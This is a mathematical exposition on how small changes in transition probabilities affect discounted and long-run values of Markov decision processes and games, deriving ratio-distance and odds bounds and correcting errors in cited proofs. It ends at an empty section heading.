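A standard expansion shows when a long-run average approximates discounted values well. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, write the normalised discounted value of a stationary policy as g + (1 − γ)h plus smaller terms. Here g is the long-run average and h, the bias, is the total reward gained or lost relative to that average before the process settles. In the example, g is 1 and h is −1/ε, because the process misses a reward of 1 per step for an average of 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.001, these two terms give 0.99 at γ = 0.99999, which is right. At γ = 0.999 they give 0, but the value is 0.50. The average is a good approximation only if 1 − γ is much smaller than ε, so no fixed discount factor is close enough to 1 for every ε.

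### Closed classes

Under a fixed stationary policy, the process eventually enters a closed class and stays there. The long-run average from a given state depends only on the probability of ending up in each closed class and the average reward inside it. In Solan's original model, {s} and {t} are both closed classes. With the new transition, {s} is no longer closed. The process eventually leaves s permanently, so the long-run average depends only on the reward at t.

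When a new transition lets a good state leak into a bad one, as in Lobel and Parr's worst case, the good state's long-run value falls from 1 to 0, however small the leak's probability (Laraki and Sudderth, 2016, *A Continuity Question of Dubins and Savage*). If the leak has probability 0.001, the good state's normalised value is 0.99 at γ = 0.9, 0.50 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99999.

If the process can leave s for either G or B, the long-run value of s depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.001 for G and 0.003 for B give s a value of 1/4, and dividing both by a million doesn't change that value. Models arbitrarily close to the one with no exits can therefore give s any long-run value from 0 to 1.

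Many new transitions change long-run values only slightly. Suppose the process moves from s to G with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays in s, and a perturbation adds a transition from s to B with probability 0.001, reducing the probability of staying by the same amount. The supports now differ, but the closed classes are {G} and {B} in both models. The value of s falls only from 1 to 0.5/0.501, or about 0.998, because the process spends about two steps in s and is unlikely to take the rare transition in that time. A new transition inside a closed class can also have little effect. If a process alternates between a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0, its average reward is 0.5. If it instead has a 1% chance of staying in the state with reward 1 at each step there, the average rises to about 0.5025.

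Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton call a perturbation regular if the closed classes stay the same when it is small enough. The long-run averages then converge to those of the original chain as the perturbation shrinks. Regularity is sufficient for this convergence but not necessary, since the average can also be stable when it is the same from every starting state. The condition also gives no bound on how small the perturbation must be. If the process in the example moved from s to G with probability 0.001 instead of 0.5, the new transition to B would halve the value of s, even though the closed classes would stay the same.

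In an MDP, each stationary policy has its own closed classes, and a new transition can change which policy is best. Suppose the decision-maker in s can again wait for 0.55 per step or try to reach G, which now succeeds with probability ε at each step and otherwise leaves the process in s with no reward. If ε = 0, trying earns nothing and the optimal long-run value is 0.55. For any positive ε, always trying has a long-run value of 1, so the optimal value jumps by 0.45 and the optimal action changes from waiting to trying. A decision-maker who discounts future rewards switches only if ε is large enough. At ε = 0.001, trying is better than waiting only when the discount factor γ is above about 0.9992.

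A second action can also limit a loss. If the good state in the leaking example has a safe action with reward 0.9 and no leak, the optimal long-run value falls from 1 to 0.9 when the leak appears, instead of to 0.

### Casinos

The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage noticed a similar discontinuity in their theory of gambling, published in 1965. In one of their games, a player with a fortune x between 0 and 1 tries to reach a fortune of 1. The player may stake any part of the fortune, and either wins an amount equal to the stake, with probability w, or loses the stake. Laraki and Sudderth give the best probability of success for each w. If w is above 1/2, the player can succeed with probability 1 from any positive fortune. If w is 1/2, the best probability is x. If w is positive but below 1/2, the best probability is less than x, and one optimal strategy is bold play, which means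 staking the whole fortune or the amount needed to reach 1, whichever is less. A player who starts with 0.1 can therefore succeed with probability 1 at every w above 1/2, but with probability at most 0.1 at w = 1/2.

No transition appears or disappears here, since every bet can be won or lost in both casinos. The jump is possible because there are infinitely many fortunes and no smallest stake. Suppose instead that the player starts with 0.1, wins each bet with probability w = 0.51, and always stakes 1/N. By the classical gambler's ruin formula, the probability of success is 0.12 for N = 10, 0.34 for N = 100 and 0.98 for N = 1,000. Smaller stakes prolong the game, so a small advantage adds up over more bets. For any fixed N there are finitely many fortunes, and the probability of success falls continuously to 0.1 as w falls to 1/2.

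Dubins and Savage suspected that this might be the only kind of discontinuity in casinos with a fixed goal. Laraki and Sudderth show that, under their measure of distance, there are others. They slow down an unfavourable casino so that each bet is settled only with probability 1/n, and otherwise the player's fortune stays the same. As n grows, this casino converges to one where fortunes never change, so a player who starts below 1 never succeeds. But a patient player does as well in the slow casino as in the original. With w = 0.4 and a starting fortune of 0.5, bold play succeeds with probability 0.4 for every n. As in Solan's example, a rare transition leads out of a state that would otherwise be closed.

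The limit can also be an ordinary unfavourable casino. Suppose an ordinary table has w = 0.4 and a slow table has w = 0.45. For every n, a player with 0.5 uses the slow table and succeeds with probability 0.45. In the limit the slow table is useless, so the best probability of success is 0.4.

In all these jumps, the best probability of success is higher near the limiting casino than in it. Laraki and Sudderth prove that jumps can only be upward when the player can stop at any time and keep the current payoff. In the limiting casino, some strategy comes close to the optimal value within a fixed number of steps k. Over k steps, a small L1 error changes the optimal value by at most k times that error times the largest payoff. A player in a nearby casino can therefore still get almost as much, and may get more. By the same reasoning, small changes to a finite MDP can suddenly raise the best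 probability of reaching a target, but cannot suddenly lower it. The argument does not apply to the leak from a good state to a bad one, because the process cannot stop in the good state and keep its reward.

Another measure of distance avoids the jumps. For unfavourable casinos, Dubins and Isaac Meilijson (1974) took the area between the cumulative distribution functions of two bets and divided it by the sum of the bets' expected losses. Slowing a bet by a factor of n divides both its expected loss and the area between it and no bet by n. With w = 0.4, the distance between a slowed bet and no bet is 5 for every n, so the slow casinos do not converge to the one where nothing happens. Under this measure, as under the ratio distance, a rare event is very different from an impossible one.

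### Undiscounted distances between Markov chains

The bisimulation metrics for MDPs discount later differences. Researchers who verify probabilistic programs and protocols often use an undiscounted version, for Markov chains whose states have labels instead of rewards. In this version, two copies of the chain start from the two states being compared. Each copy follows the chain's transition probabilities, but the two may be correlated in any way. The distance between the states is the smallest achievable probability that the copies ever have different labels at the same step, which is 0 for bisimilar states.

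Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, give a coin example in which this distance jumps. One coin always shows heads. The other lands on tails with probability ε at each toss, and after its first tails it always shows tails. The distance between their starting states is 0 if ε = 0 and 1 if ε is positive. *Continuity properties of distances for Markov processes* (2014) had presented the same example, and Fatmi and colleagues credit that paper with showing that discounted distances are continuous.

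The distance does not always jump. If someone tosses two coins until each lands on tails, and the probability of tails is 1/2 for one coin and 1/2 + ε for the other, the distance between the starting states is ε/(1/2 + ε). This tends to 0 with ε because both copies soon reach the same final state. Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if the copies can be correlated so that they meet in the same state with probability 1. Once they have met, they can move together whatever the transition probabilities are, so a small perturbation matters only during the limited time before they meet. If the copies stay in different states forever, there is no limit on how long even a tiny difference can affect them.

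The 2025 paper proves that the distance between robustly bisimilar states is continuous, and conjectures the converse for bisimilar states. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) proves the conjecture and extends the result to all pairs of states. If two states are a distance d apart, the copies can meet with probability at most 1 − d, and the distance is continuous exactly when some correlation makes them meet with probability 1 − d. The 2026 paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds all pairs where the distance is continuous.

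Fragile equivalences are common in some standard test models. For a 1,349-state model of a protocol that resends lost messages, the 2025 paper reports that merging bisimilar states leaves 10 states, while merging only robustly bisimilar ones leaves 711. For a 111,294-state model of an anonymity protocol, 81 and 38,770 states remain, respectively. These figures allow for perturbations that add any transition, including some that a protocol's design may rule out. Fatmi and colleagues leave for future work perturbations that preserve the set of possible transitions.

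This distance can still jump even if that set is preserved. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses two coins forever, a fair one that lands tails with probability 1/2 and a slightly biased one that lands tails with probability 1/2 + ε. No matter how the tosses are correlated, the coins show different sides with probability at least ε at each toss, so they eventually differ with probability 1. The distance is therefore 1 for every positive ε and 0 for ε = 0, although both coins can land on either side in each case. But if tails earns a reward of 1 and heads earns 0, the long-run average rewards of the two coins differ by only ε.

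## How does a shared support give a bound that does not depend on the discount factor?

The jumps in long-run values came from transitions that exist in one model but not in the other. If two MDPs are structurally equivalent, these jumps cannot happen, and a single bound covers every discount factor. Suppose both models have the same |S| states and the same rewards, all between 0 and 1. Then in every state their normalised optimal values differ by at most

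(1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1,

where d_R is the ratio distance. Chatterjee proved this in 2011 by extending a method of Solan's. For ten states and probabilities that agree to within 0.1%, the bound is about 0.02, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.999999999.

The proof expresses a policy's value as a ratio of two sums that combine transition probabilities only by addition and multiplication. Adding and multiplying positive numbers keeps small relative errors small, but subtraction can magnify them. If a probability falls from 0.999 to 0.998, it changes by 0.1%, but 1 minus that probability doubles.

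### Discounting as stopping

Under a fixed stationary policy, the MDP is a Markov chain with a reward r(s) in each state s. As before, we treat discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the process stops at each step, including the first. The process then stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, which is the weight of that step's reward in the normalised value. The value is therefore the expected reward of the state in which the process stops. Solan points out that Lloyd Shapley originally described discounted games this way in 1953.

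Chatterjee adds the stopping to the chain by giving every state an absorbing copy. From s, the new chain moves to the copy of s with probability 1 − γ and to each ordinary state u with probability γp(u | s). The probability of ending in the copy of t equals the discounted share of time that the original process spends in t. He checks this for a process that starts in s and alternates between s and t, with γ = 1/3. The new chain ends in the copy of t with probability 2/3 × (1/3 + 1/27 + …) = 1/4, and the discount weights of the steps spent in t also add up to 1/4.

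Asadi and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use two absorbing end states in place of the copies. Call them W (win) and L (lose). When the process stops in s, it goes to W with probability r(s) and to L with probability 1 − r(s). The full transition probabilities from s are

- γp(u | s) to each state u,
- (1 − γ)r(s) to W,
- (1 − γ)(1 − r(s)) to L.

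The normalised discounted value of s is now the probability that a Markov chain starting from s ends in W.

### Adding up cycle-free graphs

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell gave a formula for such probabilities in a 1984 book on random perturbations. Let C be a set of states that the chain is certain to leave eventually, whichever state of C it starts in. Choose one outgoing transition for each state in C and draw it as an arrow. Keep the resulting graph only if its arrows form no cycle, where an arrow from a state to itself also counts as a cycle. In a cycle-free graph, following the arrows from any state in C leads to exactly one state outside C. The weight of a graph is the product of the probabilities of its arrows. The Freidlin–Wentzell formula is

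P(the chain leaves C at t, starting from s) = (total weight of the cycle-free graphs in which s leads to t) / (total weight of all cycle-free graphs).

For example, a chain can have two transient states, a and b, and two absorbing states, G and B. From a, it moves to b with probability x and otherwise to G. From b, it moves to a with probability y and otherwise to B. With C = {a, b}, there are four ways to choose the arrows.

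| Arrow from a | Arrow from b | Weight | Where a leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| to G | to a | (1 − x)y | G |
| to G | to B | (1 − x)(1 − y) | G |
| to b | to B | x(1 − y) | B |
| to b | to a | xy | nowhere (a cycle) |

The first two weights add up to 1 − x, and the first three to 1 − xy. The probability of reaching G from a is therefore (1 − x)/(1 − xy), which is 2/3 when x = y = 0.5. Solving the usual equations h(a) = (1 − x) + x h(b) and h(b) = y h(a) gives the same result.

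Both sums must leave out graphs with cycles, even when the cycle is not on the path from s. Solan and Vieille (2002) build this into their definition of a graph in *Perturbed Markov chains*. One display in their paper has the fraction upside down, but their proofs use it the right way up. Chatterjee's notation for the numerator requires only that s lead to t, and leaves the absence of other cycles implicit. Suppose, for example, that b stays where it is with probability 1/2 and otherwise behaves as before, with x = y = 0.5. The delay doesn't affect where the process ends up, so the answer should still be 2/3. The cycle-free graphs give 0.25/0.375, which is 2/3. If the numerator also includes the graphs in which a leads to G and b points to itself, it becomes 0.5, and the result is 4/3, which is too large to be a probability.

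To prove the formula, let D be the total weight of all cycle-free graphs and N(u) the total weight of those in which u leads to t. Outside C, set N(t) = D and N(u) = 0 for every other state. The exit probabilities are the only solution of h(s) = Σ p(u | s) h(u) for s in C, with h(t) = 1 and h = 0 elsewhere outside C. So it is enough to show that N(s) = Σ p(u | s) N(u) for s in C, because N/D then solves these equations.

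We pair each cycle-free graph with each possible spare arrow from s to a state u, and define the pair's weight as the graph's weight times p(u | s). The pairs in which s leads to t have total weight N(s), because the probabilities of the spare arrow sum to 1. The pairs in which u leads to t have total weight Σ p(u | s) N(u). If the path from u passes through s, then u and s lead to the same place, so the pair counts toward both totals or neither. If the path from u avoids s, we can exchange the spare arrow with the graph's own arrow from s without creating a cycle or changing the pair's weight, and s then leads where u led before. Exchanging again restores the original pair. The exchange therefore matches the remaining pairs in one total with those in the other, so the totals are equal.

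Cramer's rule gives the same quotient as a ratio of two determinants, and *Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (2024) uses it to write discounted payoffs in this form. In the example without discounting, the determinant in the denominator is 1 − xy. If x and y both fall from 0.999 to 0.998, then xy changes by only 0.2%, but 1 − xy roughly doubles. The graph sum x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + (1 − x)(1 − y) equals 1 − xy, and it roughly doubles because 1 − x and 1 − y each double from 0.001 to 0.002. The ratio distance takes account of this change.

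### Comparing two models

We apply the formula to the chain with end states W and L, taking C to be the set S of all ordinary states. Every graph has |S| arrows, one from each ordinary state. An arrow to another ordinary state contributes a factor γp(u | s). An arrow to W or L contributes (1 − γ)r(s) or (1 − γ)(1 − r(s)), neither of which contains a transition probability. The value V is therefore N/D, where N and D are polynomials of degree at most |S| in the transition probabilities. Their coefficients are nonnegative and depend only on γ and the rewards.

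When a structurally equivalent model p′ replaces the transition probabilities p, each positive probability changes by a factor between 1/(1 + d_R) and 1 + d_R. A product of at most |S| of them therefore changes by a factor between (1 + d_R)^(−|S|) and (1 + d_R)^|S|. A sum of such products with nonnegative coefficients stays within the same limits because each term does. The shared support is essential because it ensures that the transition probabilities don't make a term zero in one model and positive in the other.

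In the worst case, N and D move in opposite directions, and V changes by a factor of (1 + d_R)^(2|S|). If V is the larger of the two values, then

V − V′ ≤ V′ × [(1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1] ≤ (1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1,

because V′ is at most 1. The discount factor has disappeared because it enters only through the coefficients, which are the same in both models.

So far we have compared the values of the same policy in both models. Because the bound holds for every stationary policy, we can extend it to optimal values as we did the simulation lemma, by taking an optimal stationary policy of the model with the higher optimal value and comparing that policy's values in the two models.

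Finally, as γ tends to 1, the normalised optimal values of both models tend to their optimal long-run averages. The bound is the same for every γ, so it also holds for these limits, and therefore for the best probability of reaching a target.

The graphs also show why this last step fails when the supports differ. Every closed class must have at least one arrow to W or L, or the arrows from its states would form a cycle. With c closed classes, each graph's weight therefore contains at least c factors of 1 − γ, and the graphs with exactly c of them dominate as γ tends to 1. In Solan's two-state example, s and t are both absorbing in the original model, so the arrow from each must go to W or L, and the total weight is (1 − γ)². A new transition from s to t with probability ε adds graphs with total weight γε(1 − γ). For any ε > 0, these outweigh the old ones once 1 − γ is much smaller than ε.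 Structurally equivalent models have the same closed classes under every deterministic stationary policy, so the same graphs dominate in both.

If all the states form one closed class, each dominant graph has a single stopping state t, and all other states lead to it. The long-run share of time in t is the total weight of the graphs leading to t, divided by the total weight for all choices of t. For example, if a two-state process moves from the first state to the second with probability p and back with probability q, the first state's share is q/(p + q). Solan and Vieille use this formula to study how perturbations affect long-run frequencies.

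In the example with states a and b, suppose x and y both rise from 0.5 to 0.55. The probability of reaching G from a falls from 0.667 to 0.645, a change of 0.022. At γ = 0.9, with reward 1 in G and 0 elsewhere, the value falls from 0.564 to 0.536. The largest ratio between old and new probabilities is 0.5/0.45, so d_R is 1/9. With four states, the bound is (10/9)⁸ − 1, or 1.32. The bound holds but is useless here, because two values between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

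### A sharper bound from the odds

A small change to the argument gives a much better bound. The proof above compares V with V′ and uses the fact that neither exceeds 1 only at the end. The odds V/(1 − V) make better use of this fact. Write M for the total weight of the graphs in which s leads to L, so that D = N + M. Then V = N/D and 1 − V = M/D, and

V/(1 − V) = N/M.

Both N and M have nonnegative coefficients, because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Each changes by a factor of at most (1 + d_R)^|S|, so the odds change by a factor of at most R = (1 + d_R)^(2|S|).

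It remains to turn this into a difference between values. If the lower odds are o, the higher odds are at most Ro, and the values differ by at most

Ro/(1 + Ro) − o/(1 + o) = (R − 1)/(1/o + Ro + R + 1).

The sum 1/o + Ro is smallest when o = 1/√R, where it equals 2√R. The denominator is therefore at least (√R + 1)², and dividing gives

|V − V′| ≤ (√R − 1)/(√R + 1) = ((1 + d_R)^|S| − 1)/((1 + d_R)^|S| + 1).

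If the odds are zero or infinite in one model, they are the same in the other, and the values are equal. The arguments for optimal policies and for the limit as γ tends to 1 work as before. The new bound never exceeds 1. For small d_R, it is about |S|d_R/2, a quarter of the original bound, which is about 2|S|d_R.

The exponent can also be smaller, because an arrow from a state whose transition probabilities have not changed has the same weight in both models. Only the states with changed probabilities count toward the exponent. In the example, these are a and b but not G and B. The table compares the bounds with the actual change of 0.022.

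| Bound | Counting all four states | Counting only a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| From the odds | 0.21 | 0.105 |

Even the best of these is nearly five times the actual change, partly because the errors in the example offset each other. The process is less likely to go from a to G, but also less likely to go from b to B. If y falls to 0.45 while x rises to 0.55, d_R is again 1/9, but both errors now make B more likely. The probability of reaching G falls by 0.069 to 0.598. When only one state's transition probabilities change, the bound can be exact. In the three-state example with p_G = 0.001 and p_B = 0.002, swapping the two probabilities raises the chance of reaching G from 1/3 to 2/3. Here d_R is 1, and the bound is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3.

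The errors often differ greatly between states, and then the worst one need not be raised to the power |S|. For each state, we can divide the largest factor by which its transition probabilities change by the smallest. The product of these quotients over all states can replace R, because each graph has exactly one arrow from each state. (This also covers stopping arrows, which don't change. If some probabilities in a row fall, others must rise, so a factor of 1 lies between the smallest and the largest.) For example, if a model has 100 states, the probabilities in one state may be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, and those in the other 99 by a factor of at most 1.001. The ratio distance may then be 1, which makes the bound with exponent 100 almost exactly 1. The product is at most 4 × 1.001^198, or about 4.9, which limits the change in value to 0.38.

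The bound on the odds also implies that probabilities near 0 or 1 change very little. If a policy fails to reach its target with probability one in a million, and R is 2, the failure probability in the other model is at most about two in a million. A policy that reaches its target with probability 1 does so in every structurally equivalent model. Chatterjee presents his bound as a quantitative extension of an earlier result that structurally equivalent games have the same set of states with value 1.

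### The number of states in place of the horizon

The odds bound and the L1 bounds for discounted values complement each other. If corresponding probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1 + d_R, each absolute difference is at most d_R times the smaller probability. The smaller probabilities in a row add up to at most 1, so the L1 error is at most d_R. The simulation lemma, in normalised form, then limits the change in value to γd_R/(2(1 − γ)). The odds bound is at most |S|d_R/2, because (e^z − 1)/(e^z + 1) never exceeds z/2 for positive z and ln(1 + d_R) never exceeds d_R. Together they give

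|v − v′| ≤ (d_R/2) × min(1/(1 − γ), |S|).

The discounted bound grows with the horizon 1/(1 − γ) as γ rises. Once the horizon exceeds the number of states, the odds bound is tighter.

The earlier example of a rare exit from s to G shows both regimes. With exit probability ε, the odds at s are γε/(1 − γ), so doubling ε doubles the odds at every discount factor. The table shows the effect of raising ε from 0.001 to 0.002, and Lobel and Parr's bound for the resulting L1 error of 0.002.

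| Discount factor | Value at ε = 0.001 | Value at ε = 0.002 | Change | L1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.666 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.99999 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.990 |
| Limit at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The L1 bound is very tight at γ = 0.9 but becomes uninformative as γ approaches 1, because the same L1 error could also remove the exit. The ratio distance is 1 and only s has changed, so the odds bound is 1/3 in every row. The product form accounts for the tiny relative change in the probability of staying in s and gives 0.172, close to the largest change in the table. The change is small at both extremes of γ, because a very impatient decision-maker rarely sees the exit and a very patient one almost always does.

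Replacing the horizon with the number of states does not always improve the bound. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 in a model with a million states, all of them uncertain, the odds bound requires probabilities accurate to about two parts in a hundred million. At γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma gives the same guarantee with an L1 error of about 0.0002. The odds bound also requires relative accuracy in every transition probability, however small.

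### From continuity to a number

Solan's draft of November 2000 proves continuity without giving a numerical bound. He considers stochastic games, in which two players with opposed interests influence the rewards and transitions. An MDP is the special case in which the second player has no choices. Solan proves that if a sequence of games converges to a limiting game and all of them have the same support, their long-run values converge to the limiting game's value. The proof uses the stopping construction and the Freidlin–Wentzell formula to compare the discounted payoffs of fixed strategies. If the long-run values did not converge, the discounted values would also fail to converge for some discount factor close enough to 1, which would contradict the comparison.

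In that comparison, the draft mistakenly claims that if every transition probability changes by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, every discounted payoff with positive rewards changes by a factor in the same range. This holds for a sum of transition probabilities but not for a product. Suppose the process must pass two tests in a row to reach a good state, and passes each with probability 0.5. Raising both probabilities to 0.55 changes every transition probability by 10%, but raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.3025, which is a 21% increase. With a small positive reward elsewhere and γ close to 1, the payoff rises by nearly as much. The claim leaves out the degree of the polynomials, which any numerical bound has to include. The continuity theorem still holds, because the number of states is fixed and (1 + ε)^(2|S|) tends to 1 as ε tends to 0.

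The 2003 journal version has a bound that is linear in the number of states |S|. As Asadi and Chatterjee quote it, if two Markov chains are both certain to reach some absorbing state, their probabilities of reaching a given one differ by at most 4|S|d_R, where d_R is the relative error. This bound also follows from the exponential bound. If |S|d_R is at least 1/4, then 4|S|d_R is at least 1, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. If |S|d_R is smaller, (1 + d_R)^(2|S|) − 1 is below 4|S|d_R. The odds argument reduces the constant from 4 to 1/2.

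Chatterjee extended Solan's method from a single discount factor to a separate factor for each state. He needed this for parity objectives, which are goals about the states that a process visits infinitely often. His printed definition divides each run's discounted rewards by the sum of that run's discount weights, which agrees with the stopping construction only when all the factors are equal. Suppose s leads to an absorbing state t, with factor 0.5 at s and 0.9 at t. The printed definition gives t a weight of 0.9, but in the stopping construction the process reaches t, and therefore stops there, with probability 0.5. The proof applies to the stopping construction.

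Asadi and Chatterjee needed a bound of this kind to get nearly optimal strategies whose probabilities have short descriptions, in games with discount factors extremely close to 1. In their games, 1 − γ is 2^(−2^B), which is 2^(−1024) for B = 10. They first delete every probability below a threshold proportional to 1 − γ. This can change the support, so they control the error with a bound that depends on γ. The threshold is small enough to keep this bound small.

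They then round the remaining probabilities to a fixed number of significant binary digits. This keeps the support the same, so they can use the 2003 bound. The γ-dependent bound would require an absolute precision finer than 2^(−1024) here. For a game with n states, a relative error of ε/(16(n + 2)) in the probabilities changes the value by at most ε/4, whatever the discount factor. With 100 states and ε = 0.01, the allowed relative error is about six parts in a million, which requires roughly 18 significant binary digits. The odds bound would allow an error eight times as large, which saves three digits.

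## Why does the smallest positive transition probability enter the bound?

Analysts rarely know the ratio distance d_R between a model and the real process. They are more likely to know an absolute error, such as that every probability is correct to within 0.001. The same absolute error is a larger relative change in a smaller probability, so converting the error into a ratio requires η, the smallest positive transition probability.

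### From an absolute error to a ratio

Let a and b be corresponding positive probabilities in the two models, with a the smaller. Their quotient b/a exceeds 1 by (b − a)/a, which is at most d_A/a. If η is the smallest positive probability in either model, it follows that

d_R ≤ d_A/η.

Chatterjee states this inequality with η taken from the first model only, and the published version of 2012 repeats it, but in that form it is false. Suppose a state has two possible next states, with probabilities (0.1, 0.9) in the first model and (0.05, 0.95) in the second. Then d_A is 0.05 and the first model's η is 0.1, so d_A/η is 0.5, but d_R is 0.1/0.05 − 1 = 1. The proof correctly bounds the quotients that have the first model's probability in the denominator, but wrongly assumes by symmetry that the same bound holds for the reverse quotients, whose denominators come from the second model and can be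 smaller than η.

There are two ways to repair the inequality. One is to take η over both models, which gives 0.05/0.05 = 1 in the example. The other is useful when only one model is known. No positive probability in the second model can be below η − d_A, so if d_A is less than η,

d_R ≤ d_A/(η − d_A).

This also gives 1 in the example. Chatterjee's appendix uses this form when it discusses small errors. For example, rounding probabilities to three decimal places gives a d_A of up to 0.0005. If the smallest printed probability is 0.004, its true value may be 0.0035, and the ratio distance may be 0.143 rather than the 0.125 we get by dividing by the printed value. An entry printed as 0.000 is worse, because its true value may be zero or positive, so we don't know the support. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits, as Asadi and Chatterjee do, bounds the ratio directly, without η.

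Chatterjee's bound on the values then becomes (1 + d_A/η)^(2|S|) − 1, which is about 2|S|d_A/η for small errors. Despite the mistake in the original argument, this final bound holds for MDPs even if η comes from the first model only. Let x = d_A/η. If x is above 1/2, the bound is above 1 and holds trivially. If x is at most 1/2, the corrected inequality gives 1 + d_R ≤ 1/(1 − x). The odds bound then limits the change in value to |S| ln(1/(1 − x))/2, which is less than 0.7|S|x and therefore within Chatterjee's bound, which is at least 2|S|x.

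The odds argument also gives a sharper bound in terms of x. Moving from the first model to the second multiplies each positive probability by a factor between 1 − x and 1 + x. The quotient of the largest and smallest factors in any state is therefore at most (1 + x)/(1 − x), so we can set

R = ((1 + x)/(1 − x))^|S|,

and the values differ by at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). For small errors this is about |S|d_A/(2η), a quarter of Chatterjee's bound. As before, only states whose transition probabilities have changed need to count toward the exponent.

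### Dividing by η

The three-state example shows that the division by η is unavoidable. Suppose the process moves from s to G and to B with probability 0.01 each, and otherwise stays in s. The chance of eventually reaching G is 0.5. If the two probabilities change to 0.012 and 0.008, the chance becomes 0.012/0.020, or 0.6. No transition probability changes by more than 0.002, but the value changes by 0.1, fifty times as much.

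The factor of fifty is the average number of steps the process spends in s. At each of those steps, the new model moves 0.002 of probability from B to G, so the chance of reaching G rises by 50 × 0.002 = 0.1. More generally, if both probabilities start at η, and G's rises by d_A while B's falls by d_A, the chance of reaching G rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + d_A/(2η). With η = 0.1, the same error of 0.002 would change the chance only from 0.5 to 0.51.

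The sharper bound is almost exact here. Only s has changed and x is 0.2, so R is 1.2/0.8 = 1.5 and the bound is 0.101.

### Multiplying by the number of states

To show that the number of states matters too, Chatterjee uses a random walk on the whole numbers from 0 to 2n. The walk starts at n and stops at 0 or 2n. In the original walk, each step goes up or down with probability 1/2, so the walk reaches 0 with probability 1/2. The perturbed walk moves down with probability 1/2 + ε and up with probability 1/2 − ε. Chatterjee finds that, ignoring terms in ε², it reaches 0 with probability about 1/2 + nε.

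The cycle-free graphs from the proof of the ratio bound give the exact answer. Each state from 1 to 2n − 1 has one arrow, pointing either up or down. If a state's arrow points up, the next state's arrow must also point up, or the two would form a cycle. Every cycle-free graph therefore has only down arrows below some point and only up arrows above it. State n leads to 0 if at least n of the arrows point down. We can pair each graph of this kind with the graph that has n fewer down arrows, in which n leads to 2n. The weights of the two graphs differ by a factor of (down/up)^n, where "down" and "up" are the two step probabilities. This factor is the same for every pair, so

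odds of reaching 0 = (down/up)^n.

This agrees with the classical gambler's ruin formula.

In Chatterjee's walk, η stays close to 1/2 however many states there are, so it tests only the dependence on |S|. A slower walk tests both factors. Let the walk move up or down with probability η each and otherwise stay where it is. An arrow from a state to itself is a cycle, so the probability of staying never appears in the formula. If the step probabilities change to η + d_A down and η − d_A up, the odds become ((η + d_A)/(η − d_A))^n, and for small errors the probability of reaching 0 rises by about

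n d_A/(2η).

This is the three-state example when n = 1 and Chatterjee's walk when η = 1/2. The table gives the exact probabilities of reaching 0 for d_A = 0.001. Without the perturbation, they would all be 0.5.

| Distance n to either end | η = 0.5 | η = 0.05 | η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.599 | 0.983 |
| 100 | 0.599 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Making the walk ten times longer has almost the same effect as making its steps ten times rarer. An error that has little effect with few states or frequent steps can determine the outcome with many states and rare steps. A bound that only adds a term for |S| to a term for 1/η cannot cover all these cases.

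The factor n/η comes from two opposing effects. The slow walk lasts n²/(2η) steps on average, so there are many steps that could be misplaced. But a misplaced step puts the process one state below its current position instead of one above, and the chances of reaching 0 from those two states differ by only 1/n, so each misplaced step matters less as n grows. Multiplying n²/(2η) by d_A/n gives n d_A/(2η).

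The walk has 2n + 1 states, so for small errors the change is about |S|d_A/(4η). The sharper bound is about |S|d_A/(2η), and Chatterjee's is about 2|S|d_A/η. A better proof could therefore reduce the constant by at most a factor of 2 in the sharper bound and 8 in Chatterjee's.

### A shared support without a lower limit

Solan proved that long-run values are continuous among models with the same support. This result describes behavior near one fixed model, but no single error tolerance works for every model.

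Suppose that the process moves from s to G with probability 10⁻⁹ and to B with probability 0.001, and that a second model swaps these probabilities. The models are structurally equivalent, and d_A is just under 0.001. But the probability of reaching G is about 10⁻⁶ in the first model and about 1 − 10⁻⁶ in the second. We can make d_A as small as we like and still get the same jump by replacing 0.001 with a smaller number and 10⁻⁹ with one much smaller still.

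A probability of 10⁻⁹ behaves almost like zero here. The long-run value is continuous near the first model, but it changes little only when the perturbation is extremely small. In the version of the example where both exits have probability η, keeping the change in value below 0.01 requires d_A to be below 0.02η, which is 0.002 for η = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for η = 10⁻⁹.

Solan and Vieille give an example in which the process never settles permanently. It alternates between states a and b, except that from either one it moves to a third state, c, with a small probability x. From c it returns to a or b with total probability λ, and otherwise stays in c. The long-run share of time spent in a or b is λ/(λ + x). If a and b have reward 1 and c has reward 0, this share is also the long-run average reward. With λ = 10⁻⁶, raising x from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ lowers the average from 0.999 to 0.001, almost the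 full range of rewards, although the support stays the same and no transition probability changes by more than 0.001.

A lower limit on the positive probabilities rules out these cases. For example, if two structurally equivalent models have ten states, with every positive probability at least 0.01 and d_A at most 0.00001, then x is at most 0.001 and the long-run values differ by at most 0.005. This holds for any rewards between 0 and 1 and any route the process takes through the states.

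If d_A is less than η, no transition in the first model can disappear in the second, so the supports can differ only if the second model adds transitions. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) can therefore state Solan's theorem for converging transition probabilities with a condition that rules out only new transitions.

### Small probabilities that do little harm

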